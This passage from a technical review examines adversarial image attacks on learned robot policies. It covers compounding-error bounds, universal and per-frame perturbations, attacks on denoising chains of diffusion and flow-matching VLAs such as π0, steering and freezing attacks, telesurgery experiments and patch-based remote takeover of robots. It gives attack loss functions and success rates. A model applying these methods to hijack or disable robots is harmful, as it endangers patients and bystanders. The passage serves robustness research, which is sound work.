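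A newer explanation is based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Activating one feature slightly activates others, and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes that attackers exploit this interference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments, in toy models and in ResNet-18, suggesting that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. ResNet-18 is also the encoder in Kalra and colleagues' robomimic policies, but the experiments did not involve a robot. This explanation is compatible with the one based on non-robust features, since a network could learn a genuine pattern and also store it in a way that makes it easy to disturb.

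### How the loop enlarges a mistake

A classifier's mistake ends with one image, but a robot's wrong action changes the next image, so its errors can compound. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Let η be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the observations that the expert encounters. Let *J* be the expected total cost of a task lasting *T* steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Then

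$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\eta$$

where π̂ is the learner and π* the expert. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple argument for the square. The policy makes its first error at step *t* with probability η(1−η)^(*t*−1). In the worst case it is lost from then on and pays the full cost for the remaining *T*−*t*+1 steps. Summing over *t* gives at most about *T*²η, or *T* if that is smaller.

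A 20-second task at 20 actions a second has *T* = 400 steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a policy that recovered from each error at once would lose 0.4 steps on average. A policy that never recovered would lose about 70, or about 250 if the task were twice as long.

The quadratic bound is a worst case, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite problems in which growth is quadratic. They also show that growth is only proportional to *T* if the policy has a low error rate on the observations that its own actions produce and the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. Their method, DAgger, works toward the first condition by letting the policy act and having the expert label the situations it gets into, a step that plain cloning lacks.

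### Continuous actions

The quadratic bound is poorly suited to robot arms because it counts any difference from the expert's action as an error. If the expert moves the gripper by 0.3 and the policy moves it by 0.3001, the policy counts as wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can bring its average distance from the expert's action close to zero and still have an error rate of 100% by this count. At that error rate, the bound no longer limits how badly the policy can perform.

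They prove a harsher result for continuous actions. There are imitation problems in which a learner can make its error on the expert's own observations small, yet its error in operation is at least

$$C\,\min\Big\{1.05^{\,T}\,e_N,\;\frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\}$$

Here *e_N* is, up to a constant, the error that a good learner can reach on the expert's observations with *N* demonstrations. *L* limits the learned policy's slope, *M* limits how fast that slope changes, and *C* is a constant. For *T* = 100 steps, 1.05^*T* is about 130. The growth stops at a ceiling, which is higher for policies with gentler, more even slopes.

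The assumptions make the problem look easy, because the expert is smooth and never acts at random, and disturbances to the system die out exponentially fast, both without control and under the expert. But the learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions and can't practice on it. The result applies to learned policies that depend smoothly on the current state alone, with any added randomness the same in every state. It describes the worst cases, so it doesn't imply that a typical robot task behaves this way.

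In their proof, Simchowitz and colleagues construct two systems whose demonstrations look identical because the expert never moves in one particular direction. The learned policy still has some slope, *a*, in that direction, but the demonstrations don't determine it. For one choice of their parameter, a policy that matches the demonstrations multiplies any deviation in that direction at each step by |1.4 + *a*| in one system and by |*a* − 0.9| in the other. The best compromise is *a* = −0.25, which gives a factor of 1.15 in both. No slope brings both factors below 1, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in.

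If the system is unstable without control, errors can grow exponentially for every learner that relies only on demonstrations, however complex its policy. But plain cloning avoids this problem if the expert's trajectories are spread out enough to cover the area around the path, the expert and the learned policy are smooth, and the expert keeps the system stable.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a difficult example of a stable system. During training, the plain cloned policy's loss on held-out demonstrations fell, but its error when controlling the system rose. A diffusion policy did better, and executing actions in chunks removed the exponential growth in error. Random actions beat every learned policy, because the system settles on its own unless something keeps pushing it the wrong way.

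### What carries over to an attacker

These theorems cover errors that a learner makes without an attacker. They assume that the learner's error on the expert's observations is small, and an attack breaks that assumption. If a per-frame perturbation makes every action wrong, η is 1 and the quadratic bound exceeds *T* steps, which is the most the robot could lose. The exponential result describes what learners can achieve from demonstrations, so we can't use it to predict the damage from a perturbation of a given size.

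The amplification does apply to deviations caused by an attack. In the two-system example, any deviation grows by a factor of 1.15 per step, whatever caused it, and is a hundred times larger after 33 steps. An attacker could disturb such a robot briefly, and the policy's own actions would then increase the deviation.

The definition of stability carries over too, and it works in the defender's favor. Let *x* and *x*′ be the states with and without an attack, starting from the same point, and let *u* and *u*′ be the actions. In a stable system,

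$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\le C\sum_{k=1}^{t}\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\|,\qquad \rho<1$$

This holds for any difference in the actions, including a deliberate one. If no action differs by more than *D*, the displacement never exceeds *CD*/(1−ρ), which is 10*D* for *C* = 1 and ρ = 0.9. The displacement fades once the actions agree again.

A robot arm that receives relative movements doesn't correct its own position errors. If it goes a centimeter too far to the left, it stays there until the policy corrects it, and that correction depends on the camera image the attacker is altering.

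The remedies for compounding error only partly help against attacks. Demonstrations that cover more of the positions the arm might end up in could help a policy recover once an attack ends, but they don't contain doctored images. Chunking, in which the policy plans several actions from one image, helps with the learner's own errors. But if that image is corrupted, the policy may carry out several wrong actions before it uses another.

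## How different kinds of cloned policy withstand perturbed camera images

Plain regression computes its action in one pass through the network. Implicit cloning searches among random candidate actions, and a diffusion policy refines random numbers into an action over many steps, so both might be harder to attack. Early simulation results seemed to show this, but better attacks have since removed most of the advantage for diffusion policies, and the evidence for implicit cloning comes mainly from one easy task.

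### Five algorithms and one fixed perturbation

Kalra and colleagues compared plain regression, LSTM-GMM, implicit cloning, a diffusion policy and VQ-BET on three robomimic tasks. In Lift, the arm picks up a small cube; in Can, it moves a soda can from one bin to another; and in Square, which takes much more precision, it fits a square nut over a rod. For each policy and task, they used the policy's weights to compute one universal perturbation with a budget of 16/256. They added it to every frame from both cameras and ran the policy 150 times, from 50 random starting layouts for each of three seeds.

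In the results they revised in October 2026, plain cloning's success rate on Lift fell from 0.97 to 0.07, and the diffusion policy's on Can fell from 0.97 to 0.00. Implicit cloning on Lift hardly changed, going from 0.76 to 0.69. An earlier version of the study has a similar pattern and adds Push-T, in which a round tool pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. Its success rates before and after the attack were:

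| Policy | Lift | Can | Square | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 0.94 → 0.00 | 0.80 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 0.65 → 0.10 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.98 → 0.00 | 0.10 → 0.00 | 0.82 → 0.00 | 0.69 → 0.09 |
| Implicit cloning | 0.77 → 0.71 | 0.07 → 0.00 | 0.03 → 0.00 | 0.72 → 0.57 |
| Diffusion policy | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.99 → 0.00 | 0.89 → 0.25 |
| VQ-BET | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.96 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.08 |

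(The 0.10 for an unattacked LSTM-GMM on Can is almost certainly a misprint for 1.00, since the same policy managed 0.94 with random noise.)

Kalra and colleagues' headline claim is that white-box attacks reduce average task success by at least 65%. That figure is the drop on Lift, where success averaged over the five algorithms fell from about 0.94 to 0.33. It doesn't describe plain cloning, which lost 93% of its successes on that task, or implicit cloning, which lost 9%. It also isn't very stable, because the same calculation on the earlier table gives 85%.

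Four of the five algorithms are clearly fragile, even under smaller perturbations. Kalra and colleagues still found substantial performance losses for every algorithm except implicit cloning at a budget of 4/256, a quarter of the main budget.

Implicit cloning's result on Lift is harder to interpret. With 150 runs per condition, the difference between its success rates of 0.76 and 0.69 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the attack may have had no effect. On the other two robomimic tasks, Can and Square, the policy succeeds in only 7% and 3% of runs without an attack, and in none with the perturbation (see the earlier table). We can't learn much about robustness from these two tasks because the success rates were so low to begin with.

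On Push-T, the diffusion policy's score fell from 0.89 to 0.25, a 72% loss. Kalra and colleagues also describe the policy as highly robust on this task, which seems generous, although it did end higher than the three explicit policies, which scored 0.10 or less.

### Perturbations borrowed from another policy

Kalra and colleagues report that black-box attacks, which compute perturbations on one algorithm and apply them to another, cut success by up to 88% on Lift, 99% on Can and 100% on Square.

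The 88% drop is for LSTM-GMM, which succeeds in 95% of unattacked runs on Lift. The attack reduces this to about 11%, but random noise of the same size reduces it to 41%. Noise therefore accounts for nearly two-thirds of the fall, and only the rest is evidence of transfer. The size of the noise effect is also uncertain, because in the earlier version the same policy still succeeded in 84% of runs with random noise. On Square, several policies have such low success rates without an attack that a small decline is enough to produce the 100% drop.

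Better evidence for transfer comes from Can. These are the earlier version's success rates for four target policies, with implicit cloning left out as a target because it scored zero throughout:

| Perturbation computed on | Plain cloning | LSTM-GMM | Diffusion policy | VQ-BET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | 0.62 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Plain cloning | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
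| LSTM-GMM | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Implicit cloning | 0.72 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Diffusion policy | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| VQ-BET | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

Random noise doesn't hurt the diffusion policy on this task, but a perturbation computed on plain cloning eliminates more than half its successes. Perturbations can therefore transfer between algorithms with very different losses, although these algorithms all use the same kind of image encoder. Perturbations computed on implicit cloning have no effect, perhaps because that policy fails 93% of the time and has learned little that the others share.

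Kalra and colleagues conclude that harder tasks are easier to attack, but this doesn't hold when perturbations made for other policies are used against the diffusion policy. On Square, the hardest of the three tasks, the diffusion policy scored 0.94 to 0.98 under these perturbations, compared with 0.98 under noise. It was much more vulnerable on Can, an easier task.

The algorithm may not be the only reason the diffusion policy resists perturbations. It outputs absolute positions for the gripper, while the other policies in the comparison output movements relative to the gripper's current position. A constant error adds up over a series of relative movements but leaves a gripper controlled by absolute positions a fixed distance off target. The diffusion policy also executes eight actions from each plan before it uses a new camera image. A fair comparison of the algorithms would use the same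 kind of action and the same planning interval for all of them.

Perturbations can also transfer between tasks. Those computed on Lift reduced success on Can by 40% for LSTM-GMM and 45% for the diffusion policy, but did not reduce it for VQ-BET. The text of the earlier version gives a reduction of at least 40% for all three. On Square, the largest reduction was 38.9%, for LSTM-GMM. Random noise reduced that policy's success rate there even more, by 56% (from 0.82 to 0.36), so the 38.9% reduction is no evidence of transfer.

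A larger encoder protects some policies more than others, and the effect varies by task. Kalra and colleagues computed perturbations on policies with a ResNet-18 encoder and applied them to policies with the deeper ResNet-50. On Lift, the diffusion policy was unaffected and LSTM-GMM fell from 1.00 to 0.25. On Can, the diffusion policy fell from 0.88 to 0.30, while VQ-BET stayed at 0.70.

### Attacking the denoising chain

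Chen and colleagues found that the obvious attack on a diffusion policy can be slow and surprisingly weak. This attack treats the whole policy as one function and changes the image until the final action is wrong.

Let *x_K* be the random numbers the policy starts from and *x*₀ the action sequence it reaches after *K* denoising steps. To find out how a pixel affects the final action, the attacker has to trace its influence through every step:

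$$\frac{dx_0}{d\delta}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_1}\cdots\frac{\partial x_{k-1}}{\partial x_k}\right)\frac{\partial x_k}{\partial \delta}$$

Each term includes the effect of the perturbation δ at step *k*, multiplied by the effects of all later steps. Long products tend to shrink toward zero or grow very large. After 100 steps, a signal scaled by 0.9 at each step falls to about 0.00003 of its original size, while one scaled by 1.1 grows nearly 14,000-fold. The attacker also has to run the whole chain forward and backward for every update of the perturbation, and the random draws differ each time.

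Chen and colleagues get around this by attacking the noise prediction that the network learned in training. The attacker takes a good action *a**, adds noise *n_k* of a randomly chosen strength *k*, and looks for a change to the image that makes the prediction wrong:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{k,n_k}\big\|\hat n_\theta(a^*+n_k,\,k,\,o+\delta)-n_k\big\|^2$$

Here *n̂* is the network's prediction. The calculation needs only one pass through the network, so it avoids differentiating through the whole chain of denoising steps. Each update uses new noise at a new strength, and over many updates the perturbation becomes effective against all the steps.

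In a steering attack, the attacker replaces *a** with the action they want and minimizes the same error instead of maximizing it. The network then removes everything except the attacker's action as noise. The target used was an action sequence in which every normalized value is 1.

They compared the two approaches on Lift, using a diffusion policy built on a transformer. All the attacks were per-frame, with 50 updates and a budget of 0.03 of the brightness range, about half of Kalra and colleagues' limit. Each success rate comes from 50 runs:

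| Attack | Time per attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 |
| Random noise | – | 1.00 |
| Full chain, disruptive | about 70 s | 1.00 |
| Full chain, steering | about 67 s | 0.52 |
| Eight-step chain, disruptive | about 6.5 s | 0.90 |
| Eight-step chain, steering | about 5.8 s | 0.24 |
| Noise prediction, disruptive | about 1.8 s | 0.62 |
| Noise prediction, steering | about 1.3 s | 0.02 |

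The steering attack on the noise prediction made the policy fail in 98% of runs. The full-chain disruptive attack took over a minute of computation per perturbation, and an experimenter who had tried only that attack would have concluded that the policy was perfectly robust.

That comparison changes two things at once, though. Switching to noise prediction lowers success from 1.00 to 0.62 for disruptive attacks and from 0.52 to 0.02 for steering attacks. Using steering instead of disruptive attacks lowers it by a similar amount. Chen and colleagues don't explain why steering works better here. Probably the errors a disruptive attack causes at different denoising steps point in different directions and partly cancel, while a steering attack pulls every step toward the same action.

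Shortening the chain to eight steps also made the attack stronger, which fits the idea that long chains degrade the gradient. But the eight-step sampler, DDIM, usually adds no new randomness between steps, so either the shorter chain or the reduced randomness could explain the improvement.

The full-chain attack can be as strong as the noise-prediction attack. On Push-T, both lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.11, and the full-chain attack's only disadvantage was that it took about 45 seconds instead of 1.5.

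The noise-prediction attack does not always succeed either. Both the disruptive and the steering version left success on Lift at 1.00 against a diffusion policy that used a convolutional network instead of a transformer. Kalra and colleagues also attacked the convolutional version, with about twice the perturbation budget, and their earlier table shows a single fixed pattern reducing success on Lift from 1.00 to 0.00. Their revised Lift average is higher, so that result may have changed. If the 0.00 result holds, the policy was robust only to small perturbations.

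Even 1.3 seconds is too slow for a live attack on many robots. A policy that issues 20 actions a second and executes eight per plan uses a new image every 0.4 seconds. An attacker can pause a simulator to finish computing the perturbation, but not a physical robot. A universal perturbation avoids this delay, and against the transformer policies it was often nearly as strong. Its steering form lowered the success rate from 0.92 to 0.08 on Can and from 0.92 to zero on Square, but only from 1.00 to 0.94 on Lift.

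### When randomness passes for robustness

Researchers who defend image classifiers had the same problem years earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from one machine-learning conference. Seven seemed strong mainly because they denied attackers a usable gradient. Attacks designed for each defense completely defeated six of those seven and partly defeated the other.

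A gradient can become useless when an operation has no proper derivative, when the system makes random choices, or when the computation is so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Diffusion policies make random choices and run a long computation. Nobody added these features as a defense, but they can still mislead an experimenter. Chen and colleagues suspect that the randomness made the full-chain attack perform poorly.

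Randomness has a simple remedy. If ξ stands for the policy's random draws, the attacker should maximize the average loss over those draws, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta(o+\delta,\xi),a)\big]\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\delta\,\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta(o+\delta,\xi_i),a)$$

A gradient computed from one draw may be useless for the next. Averaging over *m* draws reduces the random part of the error by a factor of √*m* but takes *m* times as much computation.

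The best measurements of how much of a random system's robustness is real come from diffusion purification, a defense for image classifiers that adds noise to a picture and then cleans it with a diffusion model. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that a leading suite of standard attacks failed against this defense because of vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness, much the same difficulties that an attacker faces with a diffusion policy. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) removes the effect of the randomness by using the same random draws during the attack and the test. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, this cut the share of attacked images still classified correctly from 71.9% to 23.7%. So about two-thirds of the apparent robustness depended on the attacker not knowing the draws, but the cleaning step did provide some protection of its own.

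*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) attributes less of the defense's robustness to randomness. With fixed noise, the defense kept 67% accuracy under attack, compared with 88% for the random original. But the test used an attack from the suite that *DiffAttack* describes as failing against purification. Fixing the noise doesn't shorten the diffusion chain, so the 67% may still overstate the defense's robustness.

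A real attacker usually can't control a robot's random draws, and a perturbation that works for only some draws is less dangerous than one that works for all. But the robot makes many draws over a whole task. A policy that makes a new plan every 0.4 seconds makes 50 plans in 20 seconds, so an attack that spoils one plan in five spoils about ten. The robot may recover from some of these bad plans, but the attacker doesn't have to succeed every time.

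### The same mistake with π0

The belief that iterative policies are robust now extends to VLAs. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested several models under 17 kinds of disturbance, and π0 outperformed OpenVLA by 27.9% and π0-FAST by 5.1%. π0-FAST uses the same vision-language model as π0 but produces its actions one token at a time, so the 5.1% gap is the better estimate of how much π0's flow-matching action head contributes.

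The visual disturbances in that test included blur, dead pixels, changed lighting and random noise. None was optimized against the policy, and a policy's tolerance of random noise doesn't reliably predict its tolerance of optimized perturbations, as the linear example in the previous section showed.

An optimized attack also seemed to fail at first. Wang and colleagues' method, which pushes the action as far as possible from the correct one, had worked well against OpenVLA. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) used it to compute a small patch for π0's wrist-camera image, but the patch made π0 fail only 13.2% of the tasks it could otherwise solve, compared with 3.7% for a random patch.

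Tae and Lee then aimed at the denoising process. π0 starts from random numbers *A*⁰ and moves them toward an action in ten steps:

$$A^{\tau+\Delta\tau}=A^{\tau}+\Delta\tau\;v_\theta(A^{\tau},o)$$

At each step, the network outputs a velocity *v*, the direction in which to change the numbers. The attack looks for the patch that changes this velocity the most at the first of the ten steps and ignores the rest. With a patch of the same size, covering about 2% of the wrist image, it made the policy fail 99.8% of the solvable tasks. Tae and Lee call the reported robustness of flow-matching models "largely illusory".

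Attacking the first step alone worked better than attacking the first three steps together, which broke 77.5%, or the first five, which broke 79.7%. Tae and Lee found that the gradients for early and late steps point in partly opposite directions (the cosine between the first and the last is about −0.35), so adding them cancels some of the signal. This could also help explain why attacks through a whole chain do poorly. The exact ranking is less certain because the results for attacks on several steps varied a lot between the three random seeds.

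The first step may be a good target because the action is still pure noise, so the network has to get its direction from the image, the instruction and the joint positions. In later steps, the partly formed action also contains information about where the arm should go. Attacks on any one of the first six steps made nearly every task fail, while attacks on the last four had almost no effect.

In the five attacked runs that Tae and Lee examined in detail, the gripper closed after about four control steps, long before the arm reached an object. Without the patch, it closed around step 46. A person demonstrating how to pick up a bowl has no reason to cross the table with the gripper closed, so this looks like a clear scene mismatch.

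The size of the budget mattered here too. When Tae and Lee limited how far the patch's colors could depart from plain gray, the patch made the policy fail on at most 8.2% of tasks at a limit of 0.05 of the brightness range, but on 97% at a limit of 0.1. Testing only up to 0.05 would have made the policy look robust. Attacking π0.5, the next model in the line, took a patch twice as wide, which made it fail on 99.3% of solvable tasks.

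The attack depends heavily on having the target policy's weights. The larger patch broke only 8.9% of π0.5's tasks when Tae and Lee computed it on π0, and 24.7% of π0's tasks when they computed it on π0.5. An attacker with only a related model would therefore do much less damage than one with white-box access.

Together, these results indicate that diffusion and flow-matching policies have little of their claimed advantage against an attacker who has their weights. The same seems to be true outside simulation. Jin and colleagues found that disruptive attacks on a surgical robot reduced average success by 67% for both a diffusion policy and π0, and by 63% for ACT.

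### Is implicit cloning really more robust?

Nobody has overturned the result for implicit cloning on Lift in the same way. Kalra and colleagues suggest two explanations: the random choice of candidate actions, and training the network to compare good actions with random alternatives. They didn't test either explanation, for example by fixing the random draws.

The earlier Push-T table shows one of the warning signs of a bad gradient that Athalye and colleagues list. An attacker who has the target's weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, because they can also use perturbations computed on other models. Yet the implicit policy scored 0.57 under the perturbation computed with its own weights and only 0.24 to 0.47 under those computed on the other four algorithms. If these numbers are right, the white-box attack was weak.

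But these figures may be wrong, because the transfer table in the same version gives 0.14, not 0.57, for the implicit policy under its own perturbation. If 0.14 is correct, the warning sign disappears, but the policy no longer looks robust. With either figure, the Push-T results are not evidence that implicit cloning resists a competent attack.

The warning sign is absent on Lift, where borrowed perturbations left the implicit policy at 0.72 to 0.84, about the same as random noise did. This is only partly reassuring, because Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a system can pass every item on the checklist even when its apparent strength comes from a bad gradient.

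The choice of loss could also be a problem. Kalra and colleagues' disruptive attack targets the energy of the demonstrated action, but the implicit policy searches among 1,024 random candidates and repeatedly narrows the search around the best ones. It may settle on a neighboring action that is nearly as good, and Lift tolerates enough error for the arm to still pick up the cube. A steering attack would instead lower the energy of one distant, wrong action, giving the search a different action to settle on. A strong version would also average over the random candidates.

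Even if implicit cloning withstood such an attack on Lift, developers would have little reason to choose it for its robustness. On Can, the implicit policy succeeded in 7% of runs without any attack, while the diffusion policy succeeded more often than that under every perturbation transferred from other algorithms.

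## Disrupting a robot and steering it

A low success rate under attack shows that an attacker can spoil a policy's actions, but not that the attacker can choose them. Attackers who have a policy's weights can now stop a robot, move it in roughly the direction they want and, in simulation, usually make it carry out a different task that it has already learned. Controlling a single joint precisely worked much less well in the surgical experiments that measured it.

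### The two objectives

Jin and colleagues write both objectives as losses for the attacker to minimize. If *a* is the policy's action on the clean image and *a*′ its action on the attacked one, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disrupt}}=-\|a'-a\|^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathcal{L}_{\text{steer}}=\|a'-(a+b)\|^2$$

where *b* is an offset that the attacker chooses for each joint. The disruptive loss gets smaller as the attacked action moves away from the clean one, whatever the direction. The steering loss is smallest when the robot makes its normal movement plus the offset, such as the same reach with the wrist bent further. Other attackers steer toward a fixed action, such as standing still, regardless of what the robot would have done.

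It helps to think about the set of all actions an attacker can get from the policy in one scene:

$$R_\varepsilon(o)=\{\pi_\theta(o+\delta):\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}$$

A disruptive attack searches this reachable set for the action farthest from *a*, while a steering attack searches it for the action closest to a target. Suppose a joint's clean command is 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the attacker can change the command to any value between 0.1 and 0.9. A disruptive attack finds 0.9, an error of 0.7, which looks severe, but this result doesn't show that the attacker can lower the command by only 0.1. Two steering attacks, one aimed at −1 and one at 1, would find both ends of the range.

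Steering a policy gives stronger evidence than disrupting it about which actions it can be made to take, because the experimenter can choose in advance an action that no demonstrator would take in that scene and check whether the policy takes it. A failed steering attack proves less, since the target action may be unattainable or the optimization may have been poor, as it was in some simulated attacks on diffusion policies.

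### The telesurgery experiments

In telesurgery, the surgeon's console and the robot communicate over a network, so someone could tamper with the video on the way. Jin and colleagues gave their attacker this access, along with the policy's weights and training data. The attacker could change the camera image but not the joint readings, the commands or the controller. Hospitals don't yet use policies like these, and all the trials took place in a laboratory on phantoms (artificial tissue).

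The robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a research platform based on the da Vinci surgical robot. For debridement, it had to pick up a small foam cube from a soft surface and put it in a container. For suturing, it had to push a needle into a phantom with a raised wound. An experienced operator demonstrated debridement 80 times and suturing 100 times, and the team trained ACT, a diffusion policy and π0 on the recordings. Each policy received one camera image and the joint positions, and controlled seven joints: three in the arm, three in the wrist and one in the jaws.

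The team tried three attacks with each objective. The first two, a universal perturbation and a per-frame perturbation, strictly limited how much each pixel could change. The third, which they call the temporal photometric attack, uses a small network trained in advance to produce a new change for every frame almost instantly. Its training has no strict pixel limit but favors changes that resemble an adjustment of brightness, contrast or gamma (which lightens or darkens the midtones), so the attacked video looks as if the lighting had changed.

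The 620 physical trials, ten for each condition, included tests of transfer and of two defenses. The three attacks lowered the robot's success rate by an average of 61 percentage points across both objectives, from about 72% to 11%. Random noise lowered it by only five points.

For disruptive attacks on π0, the study's text gives the drop of 67 points quoted in the previous section, but its tables give about 57 (70 on debridement and 43 on suturing). The overall average of 61 also matches only the lower figure. π0 succeeded in just 60% of clean trials, so it had fewer points to lose. Because it lost nearly all of them, the smaller drop doesn't mean it is more robust than the other two policies.

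The robot failed its task in all 120 trials under the per-frame and photometric disruptive attacks. The universal perturbation was weaker. With ACT on debridement, successes fell from nine in ten to six in ten, a difference that could easily be chance. Small errors mattered more in suturing, where a slightly wrong direction could drive the needle into the bottom of the phantom or through only one side of the wound, or snap the needle.

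The steering attacks also ruined most trials, but the robot rarely moved as the attacker wanted. On debridement, the target was a shift in the pitch of the wrist. The table gives successes in ten trials, followed by directional attack strength:

| Steering attack | ACT | Diffusion policy | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Universal | 8 (+0.2%) | 5 (+0.7%) | 3 (+0.7%) |
| Per-frame | 2 (+0.8%) | 0 (−1.1%) | 0 (−0.6%) |
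| Photometric | 1 (+4.6%) | 0 (+1.9%) | 0 (+3.1%) |

The per-frame attack disrupted the robot, which succeeded in only two of 30 trials, but it gave the attacker almost no control of the wrist with any of the three policies. The photometric attack gave more control during debridement, but during suturing it shifted the joint by only 0.2% to 0.7%. Jin and colleagues think this is because the phantom resisted the tool during suturing, whereas the wrist was mostly free to move during debridement.

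Even a shift of 4.6% is hard to interpret, because the team doesn't report how large an offset the attacker asked for. Small biases can add up over many steps, and the team shows examples in which the gripper gradually drifts as the attacker intended. But they don't report how many trials ended that way.

The photometric attack was also allowed to change the image more. Its steering version left an SSIM of 0.83 to 0.90 on debridement, compared with 0.96 or 0.97 for the per-frame attack. Its advantage may come from the larger change rather than from its resemblance to lighting. A fair test would limit both attacks to the same amount of change.

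Speed matters too if the attack has to run during an operation. The per-frame attack needed about a tenth of a second per image against ACT, but more than three seconds against π0 and about five against the diffusion policy. The photometric attack never took more than 20 milliseconds. The disruptive version of the photometric attack transferred from ACT to π0 on suturing, while the universal perturbation transferred poorly. Neither worked well on suturing when the team computed it from debridement data.

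The nine students in the informal detection test watched disruptive attacks on debridement, 27 trials in all. These were the averages:

| Attack | Time to notice | Deviation from a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Per-frame | 1.8 s | 12.1 mm |
| Photometric | 5.2 s | 43.4 mm |
| Universal | 6.3 s | 11.7 mm |

The shortest time reflects the slowdown in the video more than anything the robot did. The photometric attack is more worrying, because people took over five seconds to notice it even though it moved the gripper several centimeters off course. The students knew they were looking for anomalies, which would tend to make them faster than a surgeon in a routine procedure, but a surgeon would know better what normal motion looks like.

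### Driving a robot by remote control

An attacker who can watch the robot can steer it without precise control of every action. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) computed four patches for each of several diffusion and flow-matching policies, one each for pushing the robot forward, backward, left and right. A person at a keyboard then watched the robot and chose which patch to show the policy at each moment. When the operator released the key, the policy went back to its normal task.

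The attacker needs the policy's weights to compute the patches and access to the camera stream to insert them digitally. For a direction *c* along axis *d*, with sign σ equal to +1 or −1, the attack minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_c=-\sigma_c\;\mathbb{E}_o\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat a_{t,d_c}(o,\delta_c)\right]$$

where *H* is the number of actions in a plan and *â* is an action the policy plans with the patch in view. This rewards any movement in the right direction and sets no exact destination, so it asks less of the policy than matching a particular action would.

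The policies controlled a block-pushing tool, a drone and an indoor robot in simulation, and a real wheeled robot in a corridor. Four researchers each made ten attempts per task to bring the robot to a target they had chosen and the policy had never learned to reach. All 160 attempts succeeded, including 40 with the real robot. Operators also drove the robots along paths shaped like letters. The wheeled robot had learned from 30 drives along a corridor, totaling less than 100 meters, so such paths probably go well beyond what its demonstrators did.

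The perfect score depended heavily on the operators' corrections. Yin and colleagues also measured the share of images on which a patch shifted the policy's planned movement toward the commanded direction at all, which would be about half by chance. It was 97% for the flow-matching policy on the real robot, but only 66% to 70% for the simulated indoor robot. Operators still reached every target in that simulation because they could see the errors and correct them. When the researchers kept a single patch in view for 150 steps of block pushing without correcting, the tool drifted steadily off its intended line.

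A more conventional steering attack, meant to make the block-pushing policy act as it would if its goal were somewhere else, failed in all 160 attempts. The policy's demonstrations had included only one goal, and its planned movements were nearly the same wherever the experimenters put the goal. They therefore couldn't use its output as a guide to the new behavior.

This kind of takeover needs a conspicuous change to the image. The patches covered a quarter of the image and could alter each pixel value by up to 64 of 255 levels. In block pushing, such a patch shifted the planned movement by an average of 146 pixels in a workspace 512 pixels wide. With a limit of 16 levels, about the same as in Kalra and colleagues' main experiments, the shift was 13 pixels. With the 64-level limit but a patch covering 2.8% of the image, it was 37 pixels, too little for an operator to steer with.

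### Making a robot stand still

Making a robot stand still is a convenient goal for an attacker. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *FreezeVLA* that a wrong movement may also move the camera, and the perturbation may not work on the new view. A motionless robot keeps seeing almost the same image, so the same perturbation can keep working.

The attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know what the user will ask the robot to do, so the perturbation has to work for many instructions. The attack optimizes each perturbation against 20 instructions at once, repeatedly replacing words with synonyms to find wordings that made the model harder to freeze. Its target is whatever output means "no further action" in the model under attack. With a budget of 4/255, the attack froze OpenVLA on 95.4% of images, SpatialVLA, another open model, on 73.3%, and π0 on 59.8%. When the perturbation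 was optimized for a single instruction, the rates were 17.0%, 20.1% and 2.5%.

Wang, Li and colleagues' figure for π0 probably applies to a related version that outputs tokens. They describe triggering a token that ends the action sequence, but the original π0 generates its actions by flow matching and has no such token.

The experiments scored individual images from simulated tasks and didn't use a physical robot. The argument that a frozen robot stays frozen is plausible, but the score doesn't measure how long the effect lasts. A person walking past or a change in the light would alter the image even if the robot stayed still.

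Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, followed the robot over whole runs. Their attack, DURA, uses an image-generating diffusion model to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. It tries to make the policy output a fixed action, either standing still or moving forward. The white-box version uses the policy's weights. The black-box version lets the attacker send images and instructions to the policy and read the actions it returns, which is more access than an attacker has when relying on transfer alone. By default, the black-box version uses 204,800 queries to make one patch, which would take more than nine hours at OpenVLA's usual speed of about six actions a second.

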